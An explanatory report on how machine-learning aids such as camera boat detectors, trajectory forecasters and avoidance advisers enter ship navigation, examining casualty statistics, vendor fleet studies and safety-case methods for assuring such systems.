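# Machine learning and big data in ship navigation support, and where their reliability is hardest to assure

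## How ships are navigated and where learned systems enter

Navigating a ship means taking it from one port to another without running aground or hitting anything. On a merchant ship, one officer at a time does most of this work from the bridge, using radar, radio, satellite positioning and an electronic chart. Suppliers and researchers have been adding software trained on recorded data to detect boats in camera images, predict where other ships will go, suggest course changes, plan routes, or alert a station ashore to unusual behaviour. Most of this software is decision support, meaning that it informs or advises the person navigating but does not steer the ship.

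### A watch on the bridge

A watch is a turn of duty, often four hours long, during which the officer of the watch is in charge of navigation. The rules for watches come from the STCW Code, the international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, which the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) reprints in *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013). When a watch begins at midnight, the relieving officer may not take over until their eyes have adjusted to the dark. Before taking over, the officer also checks the ship's position, course, speed and draught, the master's standing orders, the compass errors, the state of the equipment, and the ships in sight or known to be near. If the officer going off duty is taking action to avoid a hazard, the officers delay the handover until that action is complete.

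From then on the new officer is responsible for the ship's safety, even with the master on the bridge, until the two agree that the master has taken over. Someone must keep a lookout by sight and hearing at all times. The officer may do this alone in daylight if conditions are easy, but at night a second person stands lookout. The officer takes compass bearings of approaching ships and checks that the ship is holding its planned track. At least once a watch, the officer also finds the compass error and tests the autopilot by hand. The officer calls the master if visibility falls, the traffic is worrying, or a landmark fails to appear when it should, but acts first if there is no time. The officer must also know the capabilities and limitations of every electronic aid on board, a duty that applies directly to new software.

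Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it can show a coastline, a buoy or a fishing boat that carries no equipment of its own. *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, covers sets installed since July 2008. Range must be accurate to within 30 metres or 1 per cent of the range scale in use, whichever is greater, and bearing to within one degree. A tracking computer follows each chosen echo from scan to scan and must show the trend of the other ship's motion within one minute and a prediction within three. Accuracy can drop sharply while either ship is turning, and rain and waves hide weak echoes. Manufacturers must tell officers in the manual how much detection suffers in light rain, in heavy rain and in two sea states.

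The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. It supplies much that radar cannot, such as another ship's name, type, length and destination. The Nautical Institute's *How AIS works and what it does* gives an interval of two to ten seconds between position reports under way. The newer IMO *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024), for sets installed from 2029, tie the interval to speed. A ship on a steady course at 15 knots reports every six seconds, moving about 46 metres between reports. The SOLAS convention on safety of life at sea requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*. Small commercial vessels and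 cruising yachts need not carry it, according to the British boating association's page *Automatic identification system (AIS)*, so an AIS display can be empty even when vessels are nearby.

A ship gets its own position and the time from GNSS, the satellite navigation systems such as GPS. Its electronic chart plots that position and its AIS broadcasts it, so a faulty or falsified satellite signal puts the same error on the ship's chart and on the screens of every ship in range.

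The electronic chart system, ECDIS, draws the ship's position and planned route over the charted depths. The International Hydrographic Organization's *ENC & ECDIS* lists the conditions for replacing paper charts with ECDIS: up-to-date charts, an independent back-up, and type approval, which certifies that a model of equipment meets a set standard. In coastal waters, the STCW Code still calls for the officer to check the plotted position by independent means, such as a radar range to a headland.

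Radar and AIS often report the same ship. When the two agree closely enough in position and motion, IMO requires the display to merge them into one symbol and show the AIS data by default. If they later differ, the display splits the symbol in two without raising an alarm, so the officer has to notice the split.

### The closest point of approach

Whether two ships will come too close is a matter of geometry as long as both hold course and speed. Write **r** for the other ship's position relative to own ship, and **v** for its relative velocity, which is the other ship's velocity minus own ship's. After a time *t* the other ship lies at **r** + **v***t*, and the square of its distance is |**r**|² + 2*t*(**r**·**v**) + *t*²|**v**|². Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment of least distance, the time to closest point of approach (TCPA), and from it the distance itself (CPA):

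$$\mathrm{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^{2}}, \qquad \mathrm{CPA} = \left|\,\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,\mathrm{TCPA}\,\right|$$

A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If **v** is zero, the distance between them stays constant and TCPA is undefined.

Suppose own ship heads north at 15 knots, and another ship, 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, heads west at 15 knots. Writing the east component first, **r** = (4, 4) and **v** = (−15, 0) − (0, 15) = (−15, −15). Then **r**·**v** = −120 and |**v**|² = 450, so TCPA is 120/450 of an hour, or 16 minutes. In that time the relative position changes by (−4, −4), to (0, 0). The CPA is therefore zero, and the ships meet 4 nautical miles north of own ship's current position.

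After eight minutes, halfway there, the other ship is 2 miles east and 2 miles north of the officer's ship, so its bearing is still exactly north-east. A steady bearing with a shrinking distance is the traditional sign of a collision course, which is why the officer takes those compass bearings. The COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, determine which ship must give way.

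The CPA and TCPA are sensitive to the inputs. If the other ship is actually making 13 knots, the CPA becomes 0.4 miles and the TCPA about 17 minutes. If it turns, both figures are immediately out of date.

A standard radar alarm uses these two numbers. The officer sets a limit for each, and the alarm sounds when a tracked ship's CPA and TCPA are both below their limits. This rule can give a late warning when a ship closes slowly. If the limits are 1 mile and 12 minutes, and a ship 0.9 miles away on the beam is closing directly at one knot, its CPA is zero but its TCPA is 54 minutes. The alarm does not sound until the ship is 0.2 miles away. Anyone can find this flaw with simple arithmetic, because the whole rule is two comparisons that a person wrote down.

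### Rules that nobody wrote

To produce a rule by machine learning, a developer instead picks a general formula with many adjustable numbers and collects examples of the task. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs match the examples well. For a boat detector, the examples are pictures in which people have marked the boats, and no one writes down what a boat looks like. Deep learning is the branch that uses neural networks, which are formulas built up in many layers. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, instead of using marked examples, and the algorithm favours the actions that score well.

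A trained model whose numbers no longer change will usually give the same output for the same input, just as the radar alarm does. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), a proposal for IMO standards on AI in bridge equipment, is therefore a little misleading when it contrasts the statistical patterns behind learned outputs with the deterministic "if-then" logic of traditional software. But nobody can tell from a model's numbers where it will go wrong. The Commission expects learned systems to do well in the conditions they were trained on and to fail in rare ones, such as extreme weather, degraded sensors and novel vessel designs. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data a model receives in use differ from the data developers trained or tested it on.

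"Big data" in shipping means primarily the archives of AIS messages. At the reporting intervals in the 2024 standard, a ship steaming at 15 knots sends 14,400 position reports a day, and *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) puts the number of ships tracked worldwide at more than a million. Austria, Belgium and other states credit AIS with making data abundant in *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a paper for the IMO, but add that data entry could still be improved. Ships also record engine load, fuel flow, vibration, motion, weather, radar pictures and video. Reiner (2026), in *AI at Sea*, warns that drifting sensors, missing values and inconsistent naming limit what any model can do with these data.

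The size of AIS archives can also obscure how few collisions they contain. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) surveys research that learns from these archives, chiefly about ships' paths and, after that, collision avoidance. In one project, developers trained a neural network to make avoidance decisions for unmanned craft, using encounters that had ended well. Those encounters are sensible examples to copy, but they include no collisions.

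### Five uses

Learned functions tend to reach the bridge as features of existing equipment. The Commission lists object classification in radar, anti-grounding alerts in the electronic chart, traffic analysis in AIS and decision support in integrated bridge systems. Learned functions can be grouped by task into five uses.

| Use | Input | Output | Who acts on it | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
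| Detecting objects | Video, thermal images, radar pictures | Marked objects, with type and bearing | Officer of the watch | A small craft goes unnoticed, or false objects distract from a real one |
| Predicting traffic | Recent tracks and AIS archives | Likely future paths of other ships | Officer of the watch, or a traffic operator ashore | The officer counts on a ship to hold its course just before it turns |
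| Advising on avoidance | Own ship's motion, nearby ships, charted dangers | A suggested change of course or speed | Officer of the watch | A turn towards another ship or into shallow water |
| Planning routes | Charts, weather forecasts, fuel and engine records | Waypoints and speeds | Master, ship's officers, company office | A track across a shoal or into dangerous seas |
| Monitoring from shore | AIS reports from a whole region | Alerts about particular ships | Traffic operator, coastguard or company | An emergency goes unanswered, or false alerts bury it |

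The most straightforward use of a learned system is detecting other craft in camera images. The camera picks up craft that send no AIS signal and return a weak radar echo, and the software draws a box around each one on a screen. This supplements the lookout, and the officer can often check a detection by looking out of the window.

Prediction is harder to check because the predicted event has not happened yet. The CPA formula already makes a crude prediction, that every ship will continue straight ahead. Learned models try to improve on this by using archived data to learn where ships in a given place usually turn. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a survey, divides the forecast into a ship's destination and route, its likely next manoeuvre, and its response to the ships around it. Because a ship could plausibly take any of several paths, some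 researchers forecast a range of paths with probabilities. *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data* (2026) does this with transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots.

Many radar sets already offer a precursor to avoidance advice, called a trial manoeuvre. The officer proposes a new course or speed, and the computer shows how the encounter would then unfold. An advisory system makes the proposal itself. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes one such system, on a ship that navigates itself under human supervision. The software generates many candidate tracks from an approximate model of how the ship moves. It gives each track a single score that combines collision risk, efficiency and other aims, and looks for one that is collision-free, predictable to others, compliant with the COLREGs and close to the planned route.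 This search doesn't need learned components, but it can use detections and forecasts from learned models, or a trained model can replace it altogether.

Smart-Sea, a prototype from Texas A&M University, combines two models. According to The Maritime Executive's *Texas A&M Researchers Develop "Smart" Collision-Avoidance System* (2026), a learned classifier identifies stationary objects such as oil platforms in raw radar images, and a second model recommends the safest action. The second model draws on seafarers' experience, fluid dynamics and records of the ship's past motions, and accounts for how experienced the person on watch is. The team has tried the system on one 70-metre research vessel and calls the data preliminary. Platforms don't move, so success with them would be weak evidence that the system can handle ships that turn.

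Route planning is a slower process. Software combines weather forecasts with a model of the ship's fuel use to propose waypoints and speeds. The STCW Code requires someone to check the courses before the voyage begins. The route to be checked may soon come as a file from an office ashore. The UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO, 2025) reports that every electronic chart system newly installed from 2029 must meet a standard revised to let ships and shore offices exchange route plans digitally.

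Staff ashore could not watch a million ships by eye, so software flags events for them. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* lists the kinds of event: a ship off its route, unexpected activity, a late arrival, two ships closing on each other, and entry into a forbidden zone. Several of these need only a fixed rule. Learned models are useful for deciding what activity is "unexpected", and an operator will find those alerts the hardest to check.

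*Review of intelligent maritime transportation systems facilitated by deep learning* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, prediction and avoidance as separate applications of deep learning. On board, prediction depends on detection, and avoidance advice depends on prediction. If the detector misses a kayak, the system predicts no path for it, and the avoidance software may then recommend a turn straight towards it with no sign that the advice is uncertain.

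### What it would mean to assure such a system

Assurance means giving justified confidence, through evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At sea, the organizations that need this confidence include the flag administration, which is the authority of the state where the ship is registered, and often a classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and surveys them.

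The MASS Code, the IMO's safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships, now officially defines some of the terms used in this field. Its full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The Code is not yet mandatory. It is for cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, and enhanced automation alone does not bring a ship under it, so it does not clearly cover a camera that advises a crewed bridge. Its definitions are still useful for such systems.

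The Code defines verification as testing that a system meets its technical requirements at a given stage of development, and validation as testing that it is effective, dependable and safe in real operation, in adverse and abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. An engineer can verify the CPA alarm's arithmetic completely, and then only has to validate that its limits suit the traffic. Verification leaves more uncertainty about a boat detector, because its developer can verify that it finds a required share of the boats in a stored set of pictures and still not know how well it will work off a coast where people build their boats differently.

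The operational design domain is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended", and under the Code it includes internal faults as well as weather and geography. For the detector, it might be daylight, waves below a certain height and a clean lens. Under the Code, a system should also be able to detect whether it is inside that range. Checking for daylight is easy enough, but checking whether the boats in view are like those in the training pictures is much harder.

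A safety case combines all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. The Code does not define "safety case" or "assurance"; both terms come from general safety engineering.

There is disagreement about how far such arguments can justify using a learned system on the bridge. One view is that learned aids already make ships safer, and that the record of the ships now using them justifies fitting more. Another is that engineers can extend their existing assurance methods to learned components if each system has a stated domain, a safety case and independent checks while it runs. A third is that binding performance standards must come first, because without a common test neither a manufacturer nor a flag administration can show that a learned system is fit for the bridge.

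## The case that learned aids already make navigation safer

Shipowners and suppliers who favour learned aids point first to the limits of human watchkeepers. Most casualties at sea involve something a person did or failed to do. Watchkeepers get tired and bored, and they see badly at night. A camera with trained software covers many directions at once throughout the night. If it picks up a fishing boat that radar and AIS have missed, the officer has more time to decide what to do.

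Officials with nothing to sell agree with much of this. Riviera (2025), a trade publisher, quotes Captain Moll, the UK's chief accident investigator, as saying "Humans do not make good monitors". Moll argues that watchkeepers with too little to do will find something else to occupy them. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA, 2025) blames poor lookout and watchkeeping for several recent collisions and groundings in which people died or were seriously injured. It also warns that fatigue makes watchkeepers less capable, and that the effect worsens the longer the fatigue lasts.

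Orca AI sells a camera system of this kind. Its technology chief, Dor Raviv, likens the system in Riviera's *AI reduces crew fatigue and accident risks* to a co-pilot that alerts the crew to hazards and lightens their mental load. At an Orca AI panel with ship captains, Captain Kapoor described a watchkeeper in their early twenties coping with 30 to 40 pieces of equipment, and argued that AI will succeed only if it makes the work simpler.

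### What "human action" means in the casualty figures

The usual source for the claim about human action is the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which collects casualty reports from EU states, Iceland and Norway. EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) covers 26,751 casualties and incidents from 2015 to 2024, in which 609 people died. Among events affecting the ship itself, loss of propulsion was the most common, at 22.0 per cent, followed by collision at 20.5 per cent. Collisions caused a third of the deaths in that group, more than any other type of event.

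Investigators break a casualty down into accident events, which are the things that went wrong, and contributing factors, which are the conditions behind them. If an officer fails to notice an approaching ship, that is an accident event of the "human action" type. A week of short sleep would be a contributing factor. EMSA's percentages count one or the other:

| Share | What EMSA counted |
|---|---|
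| 57.7% | Accident events that were human actions |
| 64.5% | Contributing factors that lay behind a human action |
| 50.5% | Contributing factors in the category "human behaviour" |
| 78.8% | Contributing factors in either of the two groups above |

EMSA's executive summary mislabels two of these figures, presenting the 64.5 per cent as a share of accident events and the 78.8 per cent as a share of investigated casualties. The Maritime Executive repeated the error when it called human error the main cause of collisions, although the figures cover every kind of casualty, including engine failures and people falling on deck.

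EMSA's category "human behaviour" is also very wide, covering maintenance, ship design and equipment purchasing. It made up 55.7 per cent of the contributing factors behind equipment failures, slightly more than its 54.5 per cent share of those behind human actions. A designer's mistake that leads to an engine breakdown therefore adds to the 78.8 per cent, although a camera on the bridge would not have prevented it. The sample also leans towards the worst accidents, because investigators opened cases on about 4 per cent of all casualties and incidents but on 84 per cent of the very serious ones.

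EMSA's *Safety Analysis of EMCIP Data* (2022) is a better guide for a camera system. It draws on 351 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts (a contact is a ship striking an object such as a quay). Its figures give the suppliers' premise more support, with human action making up 78.0 per cent of the accident events and 83.5 per cent of those behind collisions. Yet EMSA rejects the usual conclusion from such figures. It treats a human error as the starting point of an investigation, and looks for its causes in staffing, procedures, company pressure and equipment design.

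The same investigations give some idea of how much a camera could help. Investigators recorded 225 problems of observation, and in 129 of them someone overlooked a signal, a cue or a measurement. A system that spots boats and draws attention to them addresses those problems directly. But investigators also recorded 255 problems of interpretation, such as a late or wrong diagnosis, and 229 of planning. Such a system does little for an officer who has already seen the other ship and chosen a bad manoeuvre.

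Fatigue accounted for only 32 of the 1,637 contributing factors. That seems low for a central part of the argument, but fatigue may be hard to establish afterwards, and the timing of collisions suggests that nights are more dangerous than one would expect from that figure. About 42 per cent of collisions in open seas happened between midnight and six in the morning, a quarter of the day. Darkness and thin staffing probably contribute too. EMSA found that officers often stood the night watch alone, despite the rule about a second lookout. On some ships the deck crew had spent the day cleaning cargo holds and were asleep. A thermal camera or a lookout would help an officer in that position.

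In 16 of the investigations, crews had switched off the bridge alarm that checks whether the watchkeeper is still alert. Before the *Consouth* and *Pirireis* collided off Greece in 2013, the chief officer of one ship had left that alarm off because he did not feel tired. Crews also silenced chart alarms that kept going off near ports. They could do the same to a new system that often sounds needlessly, so its rate of false alerts matters as much as its ability to detect hazards.

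These figures show plenty of room for improvement on the bridge, but they can't show how many accidents a learned aid would prevent. People do nearly all the navigating, so their actions appear in nearly all navigation accidents, and EMSA has no count of the collisions that an alert officer avoided. Someone has to try a particular product on ships to find out whether it makes navigation safer.

### Five days in the Mediterranean

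Lloyd's Register, a classification society, did this in a trial that Clean Shipping International's *LR Assesses AI as an Aid to Safety and Decarbonisation* (2026) describes. The ship was a feeder, a small containership that serves large hub ports and lesser ones. It sailed for five days from Gioia Tauro in southern Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* adds that it went via Bar in Montenegro and covered 828 nautical miles. The route included a crowded anchorage, port approaches, open water and the Strait of Messina.

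Orca AI's SeaPod is a fixed unit on top of the bridge with daylight and thermal cameras. Its software marks and classifies objects and estimates their distance, and a display on the bridge shows the results. Han Beng Koe, an assessor from the Register, sailed with the ship and gave feedback on how usable the system was. The team compared the system's detections with radar, AIS and the visual watch.

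According to Clean Shipping International, the camera system detected close and faint targets that the traditional equipment sometimes missed. It helped the watchkeepers at night, and with small craft and vessels that sent no AIS signal. Suppliers expect cameras to be useful in these situations, so the result supports the claim that a camera can help on a working bridge.

Neither Clean Shipping International nor Computer Weekly gives enough information to judge how much the system adds. The team measured precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reports. Suppose 100 craft come within range, and the system reports 90 of them along with 30 wave crests. Its recall is 90 per cent, and its precision is 75 per cent because a quarter of the objects it shows the officer are wave crests. Neither article gives a value for either measure,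 or mentions how many objects the radar or the lookout found and the cameras missed. Without that count, nobody can tell whether the system was better than the existing watch or just different from it.

Even good scores would need careful reading, because recall depends on a full list of the craft actually present, and in this trial that list could come only from the instruments and people on board. A kayak that all of them missed would not lower the score. The trial also covered only five days on one ship, in one stretch of sea and one spell of weather. The Register was both assessor and adviser, since it ran workshops to help Orca AI collect and use feedback from crews.

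Koe said only that the trial gave a clear indication of the technology's potential. Raviv went further and called the use of Orca AI on more than 1,200 ships evidence that earlier detection leads to safer navigation. Many shipowners evidently think the system is worth having, and they may be right, but their reasons could include fuel savings, insurance or a wish to keep up with competitors.

### Coaching captains at Seaspan

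One such owner is Seaspan, which took Orca AI from limited trials to 100 ships. Torsten Pedersen, who worked on the rollout and now runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's own fleet, described it in The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*. His team concentrated on arrivals and departures, where mistakes have the most serious consequences. Staff analysed the recorded manoeuvres in detail, gave captains feedback on their ship handling, and recognised the best captains.

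Some of the risky patterns came from decisions by pilots, the local experts who guide ships in and out of port. Seaspan could use the recordings as evidence when discussing those decisions with them. According to Cargo Insights, managers at Maran Tankers also used Orca AI data to refine their instructions on speed and berthing times at the Chinese port of Ningbo.

The Maritime Executive reports that Seaspan saw immediate safety improvements, but it gives no figures. Even if the improvements were real, they are weak evidence of how well the software spots boats. Coaching from recorded manoeuvres might work nearly as well with tracks from an ordinary AIS archive, and captains may handle their ships more carefully because they know the office will review the recording. Either effect would benefit an owner, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it about whether to rely on the detector.

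Pedersen thinks the system will make able and motivated officers better, but won't benefit a company that employs people who are content just to be on board. This is plausible, and it makes Seaspan's experience harder to apply to other companies, because a company with keen captains and a head office willing to study their manoeuvres is likely to improve with many different tools.

### Counting close encounters

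Fleet studies should be more informative, since they cover many ships for months. In April 2026, Orca AI and NorthStandard, a P&I club (a mutual insurer that covers shipowners' liabilities to others), published one (Orca AI, 2026). They followed 139 ships for their first 12 months with the system, over more than 10.8 million nautical miles. They counted "high-severity close encounters", which they defined using CPA, TCPA, the type of encounter under the COLREGs, and traffic density.

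According to Orca AI, these encounters fell from 2.7 per ship per month to 1.3, or by 52 per cent. In open water, sharp turns became 31 per cent less frequent and the minimum passing distance grew by 4 per cent. In an earlier Orca AI study of 107 container ships, reported by Cargo Insights, encounters fell from 3.3 a month to 1.4. MarineLink's *Orca AI Platform Helped Fleet Cut CO2 Emissions* describes another Orca AI analysis, with 33 per cent fewer close encounters in open water.

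The 52 per cent compares two periods after installation, not ships before and after it. In both of the monthly studies, the baseline is the first three months after the crew received the system, and the later period is roughly the last three months of the year. If the cameras helped from the first day, the baseline already includes that benefit and the measured improvement understates it. The improvement could also be overstated, because crews distracted by learning to use a new screen would make the baseline unusually bad. Orca AI calls the effect "immediate and sustained", but this design cannot detect an immediate effect.

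There was no comparison group either, as the technology site Compare the Cloud points out. Over a year, officers change, companies tighten their procedures and ships switch routes, but Orca AI's press release and summary mention no adjustment for any of this. Routes could matter a good deal. A ship might have serious encounters at a rate of six a month in crowded waters and one a month elsewhere. If it spends a third of its time in crowded waters, it averages 2.7 a month. If that share drops to a quarter, the average falls by 16 per cent, to 2.25, even if the crew does nothing differently. To get down to 1.3, the ship would have to cut its time in crowded waters to 6 per cent. A shift that large across 139 ships is unlikely, so routes alone probably do not explain the whole fall.

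Serious encounters fell by 52 per cent overall, but by only 36 per cent in the North and Baltic Seas and 18 per cent in the seas around China and Japan. Crews used the system most in those waters, which Orca AI takes as a sign of its value there. If using the system caused the improvement, one might expect the largest falls there too. The system could still have caused it, because a crowded channel leaves an officer little room to keep further away, however early the warning comes.

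*When close shaves save ships*, from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, distinguishes close encounters, in which two ships pass within a set distance, from near misses, in which they narrowly avoid a collision. Ships in busy channels pass close to each other on purpose, so a fall in close encounters may include many that were never dangerous. The 31 per cent drop in sharp turns is arguably the more informative of Orca AI's results, because it may reflect fewer late evasive manoeuvres, which are one sign of a near miss. However, coaching or smoother steering to save fuel could also produce that drop.

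Orca AI profits if the results look good. NorthStandard has a reason to want the truth because it pays when its members' ships collide, but it also issued a joint publication with Orca AI. Its head of loss prevention, Colin Gillespie, says the study reinforces the club's experience with Orca AI that earlier detection can materially reduce close-quarters situations. Orca AI's chief executive, Yarden Gross, says it validates at scale what the company has seen among its customers for years. According to the press release, the improvement held across ships of all ages. The age of the bridge equipment is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this does not rule out something else that changed on all the ships during the year.

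The evidence may be enough for a shipowner to buy a camera that only adds information. Such a camera can do limited harm, mainly by distracting officers or tempting them to look out of the window less, and a reasonable chance of fewer close calls could justify the price. But the evidence is too thin to justify removing the human lookout.

A much better study would be fairly cheap. Researchers can use archived AIS reports to calculate any ship's passing distances, including those from the year before it received the system, and those of similar ships that never had the system but sailed the same routes. NorthStandard could go further and compare insurance claims. Compare the Cloud reports that NorthStandard covers ships totaling more than 365 million gross tons, which must include many without Orca AI's cameras. But collisions are so rare that even an insurer of that size might need years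 of claims to detect a difference.

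## The case that engineering assurance can be extended to learned systems

An owner can buy a camera because it will probably help, but a classification society that approves it is vouching for it on ships, crews and coasts it may know little about, so the society needs reasons that an outsider can check. Many safety engineers believe they can supply those reasons with methods they already use for other equipment. They would restrict the conditions in which a crew relies on the system, control its training data, limit the harm its mistakes can do, and write down the argument that these measures make it safe. Christian Agrell, programme director for AI assurance at the Norwegian classification society DNV, says that creating trustworthy AI "does not require us to start from zero" (DNV, 2026).

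Classification societies earn fees for assurance work, so they are likely to favour it. Their claim is still fairly easy to examine, because engineers have published some of the methods in detail.

### A safety case for a small-craft detector

AMLAS, from the University of York, is one of the most detailed methods for assuring machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) updated it and added a worked example, a self-driving car's stop-sign detector. Each of the method's six stages produces documents and part of the safety case. Engineers usually draw the safety case's argument as a tree. The top claim, such as "this detector meets its safety requirements in these waters",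 is divided into smaller claims until each one is supported by a test result, a log or an expert review.

Suppose a supplier wants approval for a bridge camera that alerts the officer of the watch to boats between 6 and 12 metres long, many of which send no AIS signal. The supplier claims that it works by day and night, in visibility above 2 nautical miles, on ships making up to 15 knots. A safety case might look like this in outline, with purely illustrative numbers:

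| Stage | Example requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Alert the officer to 95% of these boats before they come within 1 nautical mile, with at most one false alert an hour | Hazard analysis; description of the ship, its waters and the crew's duties |
| 2. Model requirements | Find boats only 4 pixels wide, including in rain, spray and low sun | Expert review or simulation showing that a model that only just passes is safe enough |
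| 3. Data | Include every combination of light, sea state, visibility and boat type | Record of sources; counts for each combination; checks on labels |
| 4. Training | Meet every limit on the developers' own test data | Log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Find all of 59 boats that the developers have never seen | Results from an independent team; proof that it kept its data secret |
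| 6. Deployment | Perform as well on the ship's computer; warn the officer within 5 seconds if the camera is blinded | Tests on the installed equipment; sea trial; log of assumptions and errors |

The first stage is about the ship and its crew more than the software. The hazard is that the officer learns of a boat too late to avoid it. If the officer needs three minutes to find the boat by eye, decide what to do and turn clear, and the boat is approaching at 5 knots, the two vessels close at 20 knots and cover a nautical mile in that time, which gives the distance in the table. Paterson and colleagues reason similarly from a car's speed and brakes. Their detector must recognise a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

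Copying those percentages to a ship would be a mistake. If the software analyses one frame a second, a false report in 1 per cent of frames means 36 an hour, or 144 in a four-hour watch, and the officer would soon stop looking at them. With 95 per cent detection, the chance of missing a boat in ten frames running is about one in ten trillion only if the misses are independent, and they are not, because a low grey boat looks much the same in every frame. A detector could find 19 boats in all their frames and the twentieth in none, and still score 95 per cent. It therefore makes more sense at sea to count boats than frames.

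Missing one boat in 20 is tolerable only if someone else is likely to see it. Hawkins and colleagues let engineers take human oversight into account when setting a component's requirements, provided they also consider automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. So the 95 per cent figure depends on the ship keeping its lookout. If the company removes the lookout, the supplier has to go back to the first stage and set a much stricter figure.

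In the second stage, engineers restate these requirements in terms of the model's input, which is pixels rather than nautical miles. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view shows a 6-metre boat, side-on and one nautical mile away, as about 12 pixels wide. If the boat is 2 metres wide and heading straight for the ship, it appears only about 4 pixels wide. If nobody can train a model to detect the boat reliably at that size, the supplier must fit a longer lens, lower the ship's speed or claim less performance for the system.

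Paterson and colleagues require the model to keep a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness and obstruction. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, recall and how closely the software's boxes fit the objects. Two detectors could both reach 0.90 while one missed mainly distant boats and the other reported too many waves as boats. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too much on one measure for this reason, and a boat detector would need separate limits for missed boats and false alerts.

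The data come next and partly replace a written specification. Paterson and colleagues want data that are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. Photographs from a quay may not be relevant, because a camera 30 metres above the sea captures boats from a different angle. Accuracy depends largely on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. There must be at least as much room for disagreement about a boat 4 pixels wide.

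Completeness requires data for every combination of conditions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three levels of light, three sea states, two bands of visibility and four types of boat make 72. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 for a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at different times of day, in different weather and with part of the sign hidden. Balance requires enough examples of the rarer types of boat.

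The team splits the data into three sets: one for developing the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one that the developers never see. It should split the data by voyage, not by frame, because two frames a second apart are almost the same picture, and a model trained on one would do well on the other.

During training, the developers record their choices and the reasons for them. A reviewer can use these records to check how many models the developers tried before one passed, though the records don't make the detector any better at finding boats. If the developers tried three hundred models rather than three, one may well have passed by luck.

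That is one reason for the fifth stage, in which a separate team tests the chosen model on the hidden data. Hawkins and colleagues want this team to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The data stay hidden because developers who saw the failures could fix the model for those particular pictures and leave the general weakness in place.

The table uses 59 encounters because a detector that finds only 95 per cent of boats has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of finding 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049). A perfect run therefore supports the requirement with 95 per cent confidence, if the encounters are independent and typical of the ship's waters. If the detector misses one boat, the team needs 93 encounters instead. Showing this separately for all 72 combinations would take 4,248 encounters without a miss, and few suppliers will collect that many at sea. In practice they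 will group conditions or add artificial images, and then have to defend that choice as part of the argument.

To test for fog, the team can add artificial haze to real pictures until the model fails. In an illustration by Paterson and colleagues, the score falls below 0.90 once the haze passes 0.5 on their scale. A ship's officer can use this result only if someone works out what visibility in miles 0.5 corresponds to. Engineers can also sometimes prove mathematically that no tiny change in the pixels of a given picture will alter the result, but as Hawkins and colleagues point out, such a proof is little guide to how the model performs in rain. The proofs also take too long to compute for many of the networks that industry uses.

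Finally, the supplier installs the model on the ship. The bridge computer may need a compressed version that stores the network's numbers less precisely, so the team repeats its tests on that machine. The team also lists the assumptions behind the earlier results, such as a clean lens, and adds runtime monitors to check them. If spray covers the lens, the officer needs a clear warning, because otherwise the display looks the same as it does when there is nothing to detect.

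Some hazards emerge only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose safety team had to reopen the hazard analysis after deployment. The software could correctly identify a cancer and still mark too little of the affected tissue. A boat detector could fail in a similar way by marking only one boat in a group of five.

Other teams have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert, a car's emergency brake and a system that recommends sepsis treatment. Their work suggests that engineers can complete the process and that it makes them think harder about hazards. The work doesn't show that systems with an AMLAS safety case have fewer accidents than systems without one. Paterson and colleagues list large open questions, including how to set precise safety metrics and justify the data requirements.

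### Why failure rates fit hardware better than networks

IEC 61508 is an existing standard for electronics that perform safety functions. It assigns each function one of four safety integrity levels according to the risk. For a function that runs continuously, the second level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, describe the standard as mainly for deterministic systems with stable, well-understood hazards.

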